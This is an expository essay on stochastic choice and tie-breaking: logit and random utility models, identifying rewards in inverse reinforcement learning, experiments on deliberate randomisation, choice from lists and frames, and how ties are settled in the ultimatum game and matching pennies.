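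Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, examines how closely the two derivations are connected. He credits Holman and Marley with showing that extreme-value shocks satisfy Luce's axiom. Some other independent shocks with a common distribution also satisfy it when the data include only choices from pairs, but once the data also include choices from three options, only the extreme-value distribution does.

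### What odds of 3 to 1 say about strength

Suppose the diner takes x over y three times out of four. Under the logit rule, the odds between two options are $e^{\beta(u(x)-u(y))}$, so

$$u(x)-u(y)=\frac{\ln 3}{\beta}\approx\frac{1.10}{\beta}$$

The utility gap is 1.10 if her precision is 1, about 0.37 if it is 3, and 2.2 if it is 0.5. We can't tell from her choices which of these is right, because doubling the precision and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two diners who both choose x over y at odds of 3 to 1 may therefore differ greatly in how much they care which one they get, if the one who cares more also chooses less carefully.

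The number also depends on the distribution of the shocks. We can compare distributions by measuring each gap in standard deviations of the shock to a single dish.

| How often she takes x over y | Extreme-value shocks | Normal shocks | Uniform shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 99% | 3.58 | 3.29 | 2.97 |
| Second gap divided by the first | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

A preference that shows up 99 per cent of the time is about three or four times as strong as one that shows up 75 per cent of the time, depending on the distribution we assume for moods. Choices from pairs are little help in deciding between these assumptions. Yellott recalls that Luce published a table in 1959 showing that the logit rule and Thurstone's normal model make almost identical predictions for pairs. All three distributions give the same direction of preference, because with independent shocks from the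 same distribution she takes the dish with the higher stable utility more than half the time.

An analyst can infer the strength of a diner's preference from choice probabilities only if the diner sometimes chooses the worse dish. If she takes a over c every time, the logit estimate of the gap is infinite, and the analyst can safely conclude only that the gap is large compared with the shocks.

### What optimal and noisy behaviour reveal about rewards

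Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, have made this point precise. They represent the goals by a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying each one by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data.

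Consider first an agent that takes only optimal actions, and takes every optimal action some of the time. An observer who watches it in every state learns the full list of optimal actions for each one. Skalse and colleagues prove that another reward function $R'$ fits this behaviour exactly when there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')]\le\Psi(s)$$

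for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Here $\Psi(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ under the new rewards, and $S'$ is the next state, which may be random. The condition means that the new rewards make the same actions optimal, and it allows anything else.

Now suppose the agent follows the softmax rule. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its advantage, meaning how its long-run value compares with that of the best available action, and the observer knows $\beta$. Only two kinds of change to the rewards then leave the behaviour as it was. One moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the action's expected reward. The other, potential shaping, replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

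$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts an equivalent amount for leaving it, so no course of action improves relative to any other.

The difference is easiest to see in a single lunch with no further consequences. If the diner takes only a and b, rewards of (10, 10, 8) for the three dishes fit her behaviour, but so do (10, 10, 9.99) and (1, 1, −500). If she follows the softmax rule with a known precision of 1 and takes a over c at odds of 7.4 to 1, the reward for a must be 2 higher than the reward for c, which rules out the last two examples. Rewards of (10, 10, 8) and (2, 2, 0) both fit, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

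The list is enough for someone who only wants to choose well from the same menu, since any rewards that fit it lead to the same choices. But if the options change, the gaps between rewards matter too. For example, if c came with a free coffee worth 1, we would need to know how far c was behind to tell whether it was now the best dish, and the list doesn't include that.

An agent who makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one who makes none. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when a person compares two sequences of events and says which is better. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, while comparisons with softmax noise also reveal the size of the differences. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, since many other kinds would not have this effect, and on having enough data to know every probability exactly. The information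 about size therefore comes from the errors together with an assumption about how they become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

Choices between lotteries can also show how much more the diner values one dish than another, without relying on her errors. Suppose a fourth dish, d, is worth 0 to her, a is worth 10, and she is indifferent between c for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of a and a 20 per cent chance of d. If she maximises expected utility, c must be worth 8. That assumption can fail too, but it differs from the one needed to infer values from errors, so an analyst could use one method to check the other.

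Skalse and Abate (2024) worry, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that no simple model of how behaviour follows from preferences will be quite right for people. For instance, an analyst who assumes a precision of 1 when it is really 3 will overstate every gap threefold. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though a more accurate model reduced them.

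### Why ties come out even

As precision grows, the logit rule approaches an even split between a and b because both dishes have the same distribution of shocks.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop that assumption. If the average shock differs between dishes, each dish's weight becomes $e^{\beta u(x)+\alpha(x)}$, where $\alpha(x)$ is a bias towards x. If the bias towards a exceeds the biases towards b and c by 1.03, and the precision is 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.03. As the precision increases without limit, they approach 0.737, 0.263 and 0, so in the limit the biases act as the tie-breaking weights introduced earlier.

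The bias towards a is $1.03/\beta$ units of utility. At a precision of 100 that is about a hundredth of a unit, far too small to outweigh any noticeable difference between dishes, but the split between a and b is still 14 to 5. A bias that shrinks to zero along with the noise can therefore produce any split between tied options, and the split is even only when the biases are equal.

### Adding a second bus

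A commuter values her car and the red bus equally, so the logit rule gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then puts on a blue bus, which follows the same route at the same times and differs only in its paint. All three options now have the same weight, and each has a probability of

$$\frac{e^{\beta u}}{3e^{\beta u}}=\frac13$$

Her chance of going by bus has risen from one half to two thirds only because of a difference in paint. With ten identical buses, she would drive only one day in eleven. Changing the precision doesn't alter these probabilities, because it cancels out of the fraction.

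She would more naturally keep driving half the time and split the other half equally between the two buses. But that would change the odds of the car against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's assumption. In the random utility model, the problem comes from giving each bus an independent shock. The larger of two draws is higher on average than a single draw, so adding a second bus makes her more likely to take a bus. In reality, a commuter who feels like taking the bus one morning will value both buses more. If identical buses always receive identical shocks, the car beats them half the time, and they tie for best the other half. The example therefore refutes independent shocks but not random utility in general, although the model doesn't predict which bus she takes when they tie.

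Duplicates cause no problem for the logit rule if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between several identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that her chance of having coffee should stay the same. Under the logit rule it does, because multiplying every weight by the number of cups leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yellott proves that extreme-value shocks are the only ones in Thurstone's family that meet this condition. With normal shocks, the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, so she would become more likely to choose her favourite drink as the number of cups grew.

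One remedy is to count the two buses as one option, as with duplicates under Fishburn's rule. That works if the buses differ only in color, but an express bus on the same route is neither a duplicate nor an entirely new option. Another remedy is to model the features that options share, as Tversky's elimination by aspects does. As Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe it in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, a person picks a feature at random, with a probability proportional to its importance, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until the remaining options share all their features, then chooses among them with equal probability. If the car offers only privacy, both buses offer only time to read, and the two features are equally important, she drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time.

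### One commuter or many

Suppose a survey finds that 75 per cent of commuters drove to work today and 25 per cent took the bus. Every commuter may drive three days out of four, or three quarters of them may always drive while the rest never do. The logit rule fits both cases equally well, because its random shocks to utility can be redrawn each day or drawn once for each commuter and then fixed.

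A bus strike would deprive every commuter in the first town of her preferred way of travelling on about one day in four. In the second town, it would deprive the same quarter of commuters of theirs every day. The preference strength of 1.10 divided by the precision also means different things in the two towns. In the first, it describes each commuter's stable preference relative to her own changes of mood. In the second, it compares the average preference with the spread of tastes across the town, so it doesn't measure the strength of any individual's preference. Commuters who always drive may be nearly indifferent between the car and the bus, or they may strongly dislike the bus.

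Asking the same people twice distinguishes the two towns. If each person's two answers are independent in the first town, only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5$ per cent of people there will give the same answer both times, whereas everyone in the second town will. Real populations probably combine the two cases, so the figure will lie between 62.5 and 100 per cent.

### Asking the same question three times in a row

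Individuals do vary their answers when a question is repeated, and this could have several causes. A person's tastes may drift, she may misjudge which option is better, or she may want to mix her answers. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) designed an experiment with 80 students in Los Angeles to tell these causes apart.

Each question offered two lotteries, and each lottery paid one of four equally likely numbers of tokens, at 20 tokens to the dollar. In three of the ten questions, one lottery dominated the other. Three others were easy because one lottery was clearly better, though not dominant, as with (23, 23, 30, 30) against (5, 5, 5, 31). The four hard questions, such as (10, 10, 90, 90) against (32, 45, 45, 56), had no obvious winner.

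In the first part, students answered each question four times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would be repeated. On one of the four occasions, they could also pay one token to have the computer choose between the two lotteries by flipping a coin. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them so in the instructions. They got no feedback, and the experimenters paid them for only one round, drawn at random from both parts.

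If tastes drift with mood or circumstances, they should not change between answers given seconds apart. Someone who has misjudged a question also has no new information when it is repeated right away. Both explanations therefore predict that answers will vary when the repetitions are far apart but not when they are in a row. Someone who wants to mix her answers may do so in either case.

| Questions | Varied when far apart | Varied when in a row |
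|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominates | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Any | 90% | 71% |

Each figure is the share of students who changed their answer to at least one question of that kind, excluding the occasion with the coin. Of the 80 students, 49 varied their answers in both parts in the way we would expect from deliberate mixing. Another 18 varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, as we would expect from drifting tastes or misjudgement, and 5 never varied them. The other 8 fitted none of the models.

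Students also chose quickly once they knew a question was repeated. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, the median time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the next two. Two seconds is about as long as it took to move the mouse, so students were evidently not thinking the question through again. At the end, the experimenters asked anyone who had changed their answer during these repetitions to explain why. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students. Of these, 41 said they had changed their answers on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify, while 6 had changed their minds and only 1 mentioned being indifferent.

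A person who maximises expected utility gains nothing by mixing, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the lotteries' expected utilities and cannot exceed the higher one. Paying a token for a coin flip would leave her worse off, but 29 per cent of the students did it at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva explain the appeal with a model in which a person is unsure how to evaluate risk. She works out how much money each lottery is worth under several utility functions and judges it by the lowest amount. Suppose one lottery is worth 10 under the first function and 4 under the second, while another is worth 4 under the first and 10 under the second. Each has a lowest value of 4, but a mixture is worth more than 4 under both functions, so she prefers the mixture.

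The results fit poorly with the simplest logit rule, in which utility is the expected payment and everyone has the same precision. In the hard question above, the expected payments differ by 5.5 tokens, and 45 per cent of students varied their choices when the repetitions were far apart. Matching that figure requires a precision of about 0.27 per token. With that precision, the rule predicts that about 75 per cent would vary between (17, 17, 18, 18) and (17, 17, 17, 17), where the difference is only half a token, but just 6 per cent did. The second question was easy despite the tiny stakes because one option dominates the other. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva tried utility functions that allow for risk aversion, whether a question was hard predicted variation much better than the gap in expected utility did.

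Three shorter experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond small lotteries. In each, students answered a single question three times in a row, knowing in advance that it would be repeated. With the hard question above and stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students varied their answers. So did 16 of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 choosing between ways of dividing money among three people.

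This is good evidence that many people vary their answers on purpose, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model would also fit if it drew a new shock for every answer, even when the person knows the question is identical. Moods seem unlikely to change that quickly, though passing impulses might. They reject indifference because exact ties should be rare, but that argument doesn't rule out incomparability, which need not be rare. A student who couldn't rank a risky lottery against a safe one might well "give each a try", as one student put it, and later describe this as diversifying.

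### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid start with choice probabilities for every menu and ask whether a person with stable preferences could have produced them for one of three reasons. They don't consider drifting tastes, mistakes or deliberate mixing as explanations.

A person's choices can come from indifference if there is a complete and transitive preference such that she takes an option with positive probability exactly when it is among the best on the menu. Such a preference exists if and only if her choices meet two conditions. The first is alpha, applied to the options she sometimes takes, which requires that if she sometimes takes an option from a menu, she still sometimes takes it after other options are removed. The second is that if she sometimes takes x when choosing between x and y, and sometimes takes y from a larger menu containing both,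 she must sometimes take x from that larger menu too.

For indecisiveness, the agent's preference may be incomplete, and she chooses an option with positive probability exactly when nothing on the menu is better. Indifference is a special case. Alpha still applies, but the other condition is weaker. It requires her to sometimes choose x from the larger menu only when she sometimes chooses x in a pairwise choice against each option she sometimes chooses from that menu.

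Under experimentation, the agent has a complete ranking and usually follows it, but occasionally tries something worse. Her most frequent choice from any menu must be one of the best options, and she must never choose a worse option more often than a better one. If she chooses x more often than y from every menu that contains both and from which she sometimes chooses y, she must rank x higher.

Four sets of choices between dishes a, b and c show how the conditions differ:

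| Choices | Indifference | Indecisiveness | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits evenly between a and b; never takes c if either is available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Splits evenly between a and b, between a and c, and between a and b from the full menu; always takes b over c | No | Yes | No |
| Takes her favourite 90% of the time and her second favourite 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Follows the logit rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

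The second row has the same pattern as the traveller's choices between Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea, and it fits someone who thinks b is better than c but can't compare a with either. In the third row, the worst dish has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen against either of the others, but no chance when both are available, because it is then only third best. No preference that leaves her undecided between the dishes would make her drop the worst one when all three are available.

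Passing one of these tests does not establish the cause. Someone who takes a over b 99 times in 100, and either of them over c every time, passes the test for indifference, but Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers a and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. The tests for indifference and indecisiveness depend only on whether each probability is positive, and the test for experimentation depends only on which probabilities are larger. None of them uses the sizes of the probabilities, from which an analyst would infer the strength of a preference.

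Even random utility models can produce choices that look like indecisiveness. Suppose a diner's stable utilities for three dishes are 1, 2 and 3, and each dish receives an independent shock of either +0.7 or −0.7. The dish worth 1 sometimes beats the dish worth 2, since 1.7 is more than 1.3, and the dish worth 2 sometimes beats the dish worth 3. But the dish worth 1 never beats the dish worth 3, because its highest total, 1.7, is below the other's lowest, 2.3. She might take any dish unless another on the menu has a stable utility more than 1.4 higher, which is the difference between the highest and lowest shock. An observer who saw only which dishes she sometimes took could not tell her from someone with fixed tastes who can't rank dishes that are close in value. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that this holds generally for models that add shocks to stable utilities, provided that the shocks come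 from the same finite set for every option and can occur in any combination.

The logit rule passes all three tests, but the preference an analyst infers from the same probabilities depends on which explanation the analyst chooses. The rule always gives every dish some chance of being chosen, so indifference can explain the diner's choices only if she finds a, b and c equally good. If she is experimenting, a and b are equally good and c is worse. A canteen manager who has to drop one dish would therefore have a reason to keep a rather than c only under the second explanation.

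## What decides which of several equally good options is taken?

When the canteen diner's list is {a, b}, she still takes only one dish. The two are equally good, so to predict which one she takes, a modeller has to add something to the optimiser other than how good the dishes are.

### Choosing and picking

Philosophers call this problem Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay, has no reason to choose one over the other, and starves. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, mentions an earlier version by the theologian al-Ghazali, who imagined a man faced with two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must be able to tell apart two things that are alike. Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal, and Leibniz held that perceptions too small to notice always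 determine the choice.

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. A shopper chooses if her preferences between the options determine what she takes, and picks if she has no preference between them but takes one anyway, as with two identical cans of soup. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks people pick constantly, in grocery stores, online and even in the voting booth. In these terms, the diner chooses a over c but picks a over b, and the optimiser models only her choosing.

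Whether a model can also cover picking depends on whether picking has causes. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that it does, and that one option may catch the eye, as a bale in sunlight might. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing. Unconscious influences could also favor the options equally, and people who appeal to them seldom identify them. Champagne would rather accept that people have a basic ability to pick.

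But something can cause a choice without being a reason for it. Sunlight might draw the diner to option a without making it any better in her eyes, and she wouldn't pay extra for the sunlit plate. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". Champagne is right, though, that a cause nobody can identify explains nothing. A tie-breaking rule avoids that objection if the modeller states the rule in advance and says what evidence would count against it.

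Elster also suggested avoiding the question by bunching the tied options together. Someone who is indifferent between a red umbrella and a blue one, but prefers both to a raincoat, will take "an umbrella". Champagne replies that this person still has to take one of the two umbrellas. A shopkeeper could use bunching to work out how many umbrellas to stock, but not how many of them should be red.

### Four tie-breaking rules

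Suppose that a and b really are tied and better than everything else on the menu.

| Rule | What the diner takes | What would refute the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, a before b | Always a | One lunch of b |
| Position on the board | Whichever of a and b comes first | One lunch of whichever comes second |
| Default | Whichever of a and b the server has put on her tray | Swapping it for the other |
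| Fair coin | a or b with equal probability | No single lunch, but a very uneven or patterned record would count against it |

Breaking ties by a fixed order is the simplest rule and the hardest to detect, because a diner who always takes a when it ties with b behaves just like one who prefers a. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, shows how this can mislead a social planner. One person prefers a to b, while another is indifferent but always takes b. Giving both of them a would please the first and leave the second no worse off. A planner who treats every choice as a preference will see a conflict and may leave b in place.

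Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study people who meet their options in some order, such as search results or candidates for a job. Their theory suggests a simple test with two dishes. A cook writes "a, b" on the board one day and "b, a" the next. If the diner takes the same dish on both days, she prefers it. If she takes whichever is listed first each day, or whichever is listed last, the dishes are tied and she breaks the tie by position. The test fails for someone who breaks ties by a fixed order of the dishes, regardless of their order on the board, because she takes the same dish both days and so seems to prefer it.

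For longer lists, Rubinstein and Salant use the condition that removing an option the person did not take never changes what she takes. They prove that her choices from all possible lists meet this condition exactly when she has a complete and transitive preference and breaks each tie by taking either the first or the last of the best options. She may take the first from one group of tied options and the last from another, but she must be consistent within each group. An analyst can therefore refute every rule of this kind without knowing her utilities.

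Someone who picks from the middle would refute it. Given five equally good dishes in a row, she takes the third. If the cook then removes the first two, she takes the original fourth, which is now in the middle. Rubinstein and Salant cite a 1995 paper by the psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld, who found that people tend to pick from the middle when they choose a product from a grocery shelf, a public toilet or a box to tick on a questionnaire.

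Rubinstein and Salant also asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more article. Seven papers, numbered arbitrarily, had passed review, but there was time to read only three. If the students had picked at random, about 43 per cent would have picked each paper, but 79 per cent picked paper 1 and only 14 per cent picked paper 5. Random picking would also have led about 3 per cent of students to each of the 35 possible sets of three, but 39 per cent picked papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19 per cent picked the first, middle and last. The question was hypothetical, and the students were picking what to read, not what to publish. Still, the result is good evidence that picking without a reason can follow a pattern that could be modelled.

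If the pattern holds for longer lists, an employer would seldom read the fifth of seven job applications. Adding two more applications to the end of the list would put the fifth in the middle and could improve that candidate's chances.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, generalise from positions to frames. A frame is any observable feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not how good the options are. Their model assigns one option to each combination of menu and frame. It is therefore a single-choice model with an extra input, and testing it requires recording the frame.

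A default is a frame that may do more than break ties. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person keeps the default if its utility plus a bonus is at least the utility of every other option. If the bonus is zero, the default only breaks ties. If the bonus is 3, the diner will keep a tray with c on it, worth 8 to her, even when she could swap it for a dish worth 10. One such lunch would show that the default does more than break ties. A default with no bonus also leaves some ties unbroken. If the server hands her c, she will exchange it, but the rule doesn't determine whether she will take a or b.

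A coin toss is the only rule in the table that leaves the pick unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the menu and the frame. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes randomising from picking, and adds deferring and judging as other ways to decide when reasons don't settle the choice. A diner who "just picks" may be following the order on the board without knowing it, so a modeller shouldn't assume that her picks are random merely because she can't explain them.

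### How a tie can look like irrationality

Suppose a diner's best dishes are a and b, and she takes whichever is listed first on the board. If the board reads "a, b" on Monday and "b, c, a" on Tuesday, she takes a on Monday and b on Tuesday. Treated as a single-choice model, her record violates WARP, even though her set of best dishes is {a, b} on both days.

How often this happens depends on the tie-breaking rule. A fixed order never causes a violation, because it amounts to a strict ranking. If she tosses a fair coin on both days, her two picks will differ half the time. If all three dishes are tied and she picks at random from each of the three pairs and from the full menu, all 24 possible combinations of picks are equally likely. Only 6 of them fit a strict ranking, so she will look irrational three times out of four, even though she never takes a worse dish.

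A tie could explain the switch, but so could c being an inferior version of b that makes b look better when the two are side by side. The cook could tell these explanations apart with the small-improvement test, by adding a small extra to a on Tuesday's menu. If c has made b seem clearly better, the extra won't be enough to make her take a.

If an analyst does not see the frames, her lists of what an agent chooses can even look inconsistent. Suppose the three dishes are tied, the diner always takes the first, and the cook always writes "a, b, c" or "c, b, a", leaving out whatever has sold out. Over many lunches the diner will take each dish in every pair at least once, but she will never take b from the full menu, because it is always in the middle. An analyst who lists whatever the diner has taken at least once gets {a, b} from the menu {a, b} but {a, c} from the full menu. These lists violate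 WARP, although the diner is indifferent among all three dishes. Rubinstein and Salant prove that the violation cannot arise if the analyst's lists include what the diner would take under every possible order.

Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who could produce the same lists without being indifferent. She takes her favourite option when she is in a good mood and her least favourite when she is in a bad one. We cannot tell her from the indifferent diner by the lists alone, but we could if we also had a note of what was on the board each day, or of her mood.

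Conversely, a consistent list does not prove indifference. Suppose a busy diner takes the first dish on the board that she values at more than 7, and the last dish if there is none. Depending on the order of the full menu, she will take a, b or c, so she seems indifferent between them. But she values c less than the other two, so a canteen manager who cares about her lunch should list c last. Salant and Rubinstein use a similar example to argue that apparent indifference in a choice correspondence may not be real.

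Ignoring the frame can also make the list uninformative. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and takes the option with the highest product. With one advertisement for a and two for c, the diner compares 10 with 16 and takes c. Enough advertising can make her take any dish, so her list is always the whole menu, even though an analyst who counted the advertisements could predict every choice she makes.

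### The jump at a tie

Suppose the menu is {a, b}, a is worth 10, and the cook gradually improves b.

| Utility of b | List | Choice if ties go to a | Choice if ties go to b | Probability of b with a coin | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | {a} | a | a | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | {a, b} | a | b | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10.1 | {b} | b | b | 1 | 10.1 |

The predicted choice jumps from a to b. A tie-breaking rule affects only the middle row, so it can determine whether the jump comes just before or just after the tie, but it can't remove the jump. Tossing a coin only splits the jump in two. The logit rule removes the jump, but only by giving the worse dish some chance of being taken.

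When two dishes are almost equally good, the diner loses very little by taking the worse one. But a cook who relies on the single-choice model may switch from making only a to making only b because of an improvement the diner can hardly taste.

Berge's maximum theorem, named after the French mathematician Claude Berge, states what does remain stable. Let $t$ be whatever is changing, such as the quality of b, and let $S(t)$ be the menu. Write

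$$V(t)=\max_{x\in S(t)}u(x,t),\qquad C(t)=\{x\in S(t): u(x,t)=V(t)\}$$

Here $V(t)$ is the highest utility available and $C(t)$ is the optimiser's list. The theorem assumes that utility is continuous and that the menu is compact, is never empty and changes continuously. For baskets of goods, compact means that the menu is bounded and includes its own edges. Under these assumptions, $V$ is continuous and $C$ is upper hemicontinuous.

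With compact menus, upper hemicontinuity means that if we take a best option at each step as $t$ approaches some value, and those options converge to $x$, then $x$ is on the list of best options at that value. In the example, a is best when b is worth 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on, so a must still be on the list when b is worth exactly 10. Likewise, b is best at 10.1, 10.01, 10.001 and so on, so b must be on the list at 10 too. The full list, {a, b}, meets both requirements, but a single-choice model has to leave out one of the dishes at 10, so it fails one of them.

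The theorem does allow the list to shrink suddenly. Dish a is on the list at 10 but not at 10.001, and nothing similar replaces it. If there is always exactly one best option, however, the list cannot grow or shrink, and the theorem implies that the choice changes continuously. Economists often assume that a shopper strictly prefers mixtures to extremes, which guarantees a single best basket at any prices and so rules out sudden jumps in what the shopper chooses.

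For many kinds of options, no single-choice model can avoid all jumps. Nishimura and Ok (2014), in *Non-existence of continuous choice functions*, prove this for models that cover every finite menu when the options form a compact or path-connected space with at least two dimensions, such as baskets of two goods. In a path-connected space, one can move gradually from any option to any other.

Two picnic spots in a field show why dimension matters. Suppose a rule picks one of any two spots, and its pick never jumps when the spots move slightly. If the spots slide slowly around each other until they have swapped places, the rule must keep picking the same moving spot, so it ends up picking the place it passed over at the start. But the menu is the same two places as before, so the rule should pick the same place as before, which means no such rule can exist for a field. On a straight path, the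 spots cannot swap places without meeting, and "take the one further west" never jumps. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Nishimura and Ok's theorem as another reason not to assume that people have only one choosable option on every menu.

The jump can also help an analyst find ties. In Danan's example, a shopper cares only about the total quantity of two goods and breaks ties by taking the basket with more of the first good. She takes (2, 1) over (1, 2) every time, as if she preferred it. But she switches to (1, 2) if the shop adds any amount to that basket, however small. If she strictly preferred (2, 1) and her tastes varied continuously, a small enough addition would not change her choice.

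The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this test informally in 1954, and Danan turns it into a theorem. The theorem assumes that the shopper can compare any two options, that her tastes are continuous, that every option has a slightly better one close to it, and that she never takes an option she likes less. Her choices between pairs then determine her tastes uniquely, and she is indifferent between two different options exactly where her choices change discontinuously. The first assumption is the weakest, because a small addition need not settle a choice between baskets she cannot compare.

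### A tie that game theory settles

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, say £10. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose both care only about their own money and any amount from £0 to £10 is a possible offer.

Game theorists usually solve the ultimatum game by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's plan must be a best reply at every point the game could reach, even after offers that nobody will make. The responder must therefore accept any offer above zero. If the offer is zero, she gets nothing either way, so her set of best replies is {accept, reject}.

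Suppose she accepts zero with probability $q$. If the proposer offers $x$, his expected payoff in pounds is

$$10-x\quad\text{if } x>0,\qquad 10q\quad\text{if } x=0$$

If the responder accepts an offer of zero with probability $q$ less than 1, the proposer has no best offer. Offering zero gives him less than £10 on average, and a small enough positive offer does better. But no positive offer is best, because he could halve it and keep more. In an equilibrium each player must be playing a best reply, so $q$ must be 1. The proposer therefore offers zero and the responder accepts.

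Nothing about the responder herself breaks this tie, as a habit or the order on a menu board might. She would be no worse off rejecting zero, but the proposer would then have no best offer. The result is therefore weak evidence about what an indifferent person would do, and a modeller who expects responders to reject zero could reasonably conclude that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of this version of the game describes them.

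In experiments, many people reject small positive offers, which suggests that they care about more than money. The argument then applies at the offer a responder finds exactly as good as rejection. If she resents low offers so much that this offer is £2, and anything higher is better than rejection, the proposer has a best offer only if the responder is certain to accept £2.

The argument also depends on the sum being perfectly divisible. If the players can divide the £10 only into whole pennies, subgame perfection allows the responder either to accept or to reject an offer of zero, because if she rejects it, the proposer still has a best offer of one penny. A modeller therefore again needs a tie-breaking rule to predict which she will do.

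## What does a list of best replies leave out in a game?

The indifferent responder in the ultimatum game had to accept an offer of zero, because otherwise the proposer would have had no best offer. In many other games, too, equilibrium determines how often an indifferent player takes each option, even though that player's own payoffs do not.

Matching pennies is the standard example. Row chooses top or bottom while Column chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice first. Row wins at top-left and bottom-right, and Column wins otherwise. Suppose the winner earns 80 and the loser 40. The table gives Row's payoff first.

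| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

A best reply is an option that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Row's best reply to left is top, Column's best reply to top is right, Row's best reply to right is bottom, and Column's best reply to bottom is left. These replies form a cycle, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's.

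Game theorists get round this by allowing mixed strategies, which give each option a probability. If Column plays left with probability $q$, Row expects $40+40q$ from top and $80-40q$ from bottom. Her list of best replies is {top} when $q$ is above one half, {bottom} when it is below, and {top, bottom} when it is one half. In equilibrium, both players give each of their options a probability of one half. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can mix. *Possibilistic Randomisation in Strategic-form Games* (Hosni and Marchioni, 2019) compares mixed strategies to the imaginary number $i$, which mathematicians introduced so that every quadratic equation would have a solution.

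### Where the proportions come from

As with mixtures of lotteries, a mixed strategy can't earn more on average than the best option in it, and it earns less if any other option in it is worse. So in equilibrium, every option a player uses must be a best reply. When Column plays left half the time, top and bottom each earn Row 60 on average, and so does every mixture of the two. Row could play top every time, or nine times in ten, and still average 60.

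If Row played top nine times in ten, Column would always play right, and Row would then want to switch to bottom. Column will mix left and right only if Row's probabilities make them equally good for Column. We therefore find each player's probabilities by solving an equation that contains only the other player's payoffs.

This has an odd consequence when one payoff changes. Suppose Row earns 320 instead of 80 at top-left, and everything else stays the same. If $p$ is the probability that Row plays top, the two conditions are

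$$\text{Column indifferent:}\quad 80-40p=40+40p\ \Rightarrow\ p=\tfrac12$$

$$\text{Row indifferent:}\quad 40+280q=80-40q\ \Rightarrow\ q=\tfrac18$$

Row's prize for winning at top-left is four times as large, but she still plays top half the time. Column changes instead, playing left only one time in eight.

Row even has a reason to prefer other proportions. In this equilibrium she expects to earn 75. If she played top only one time in eight, she would expect 75 whatever Column did, since $40+280/8=75$ against left and $80-40/8=75$ against right. With the equilibrium mix, she would average only 60 if Column always played right. A cautious player could therefore abandon the equilibrium proportions without lowering her expected payoff.

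### What people did when one payoff changed

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play several versions of matching pennies, once each. The row player earned 320 in the top-left cell in one version and 44 in another.

| Row's payoff at top-left | Equilibrium: top | Observed: top | Equilibrium: left | Observed: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
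| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

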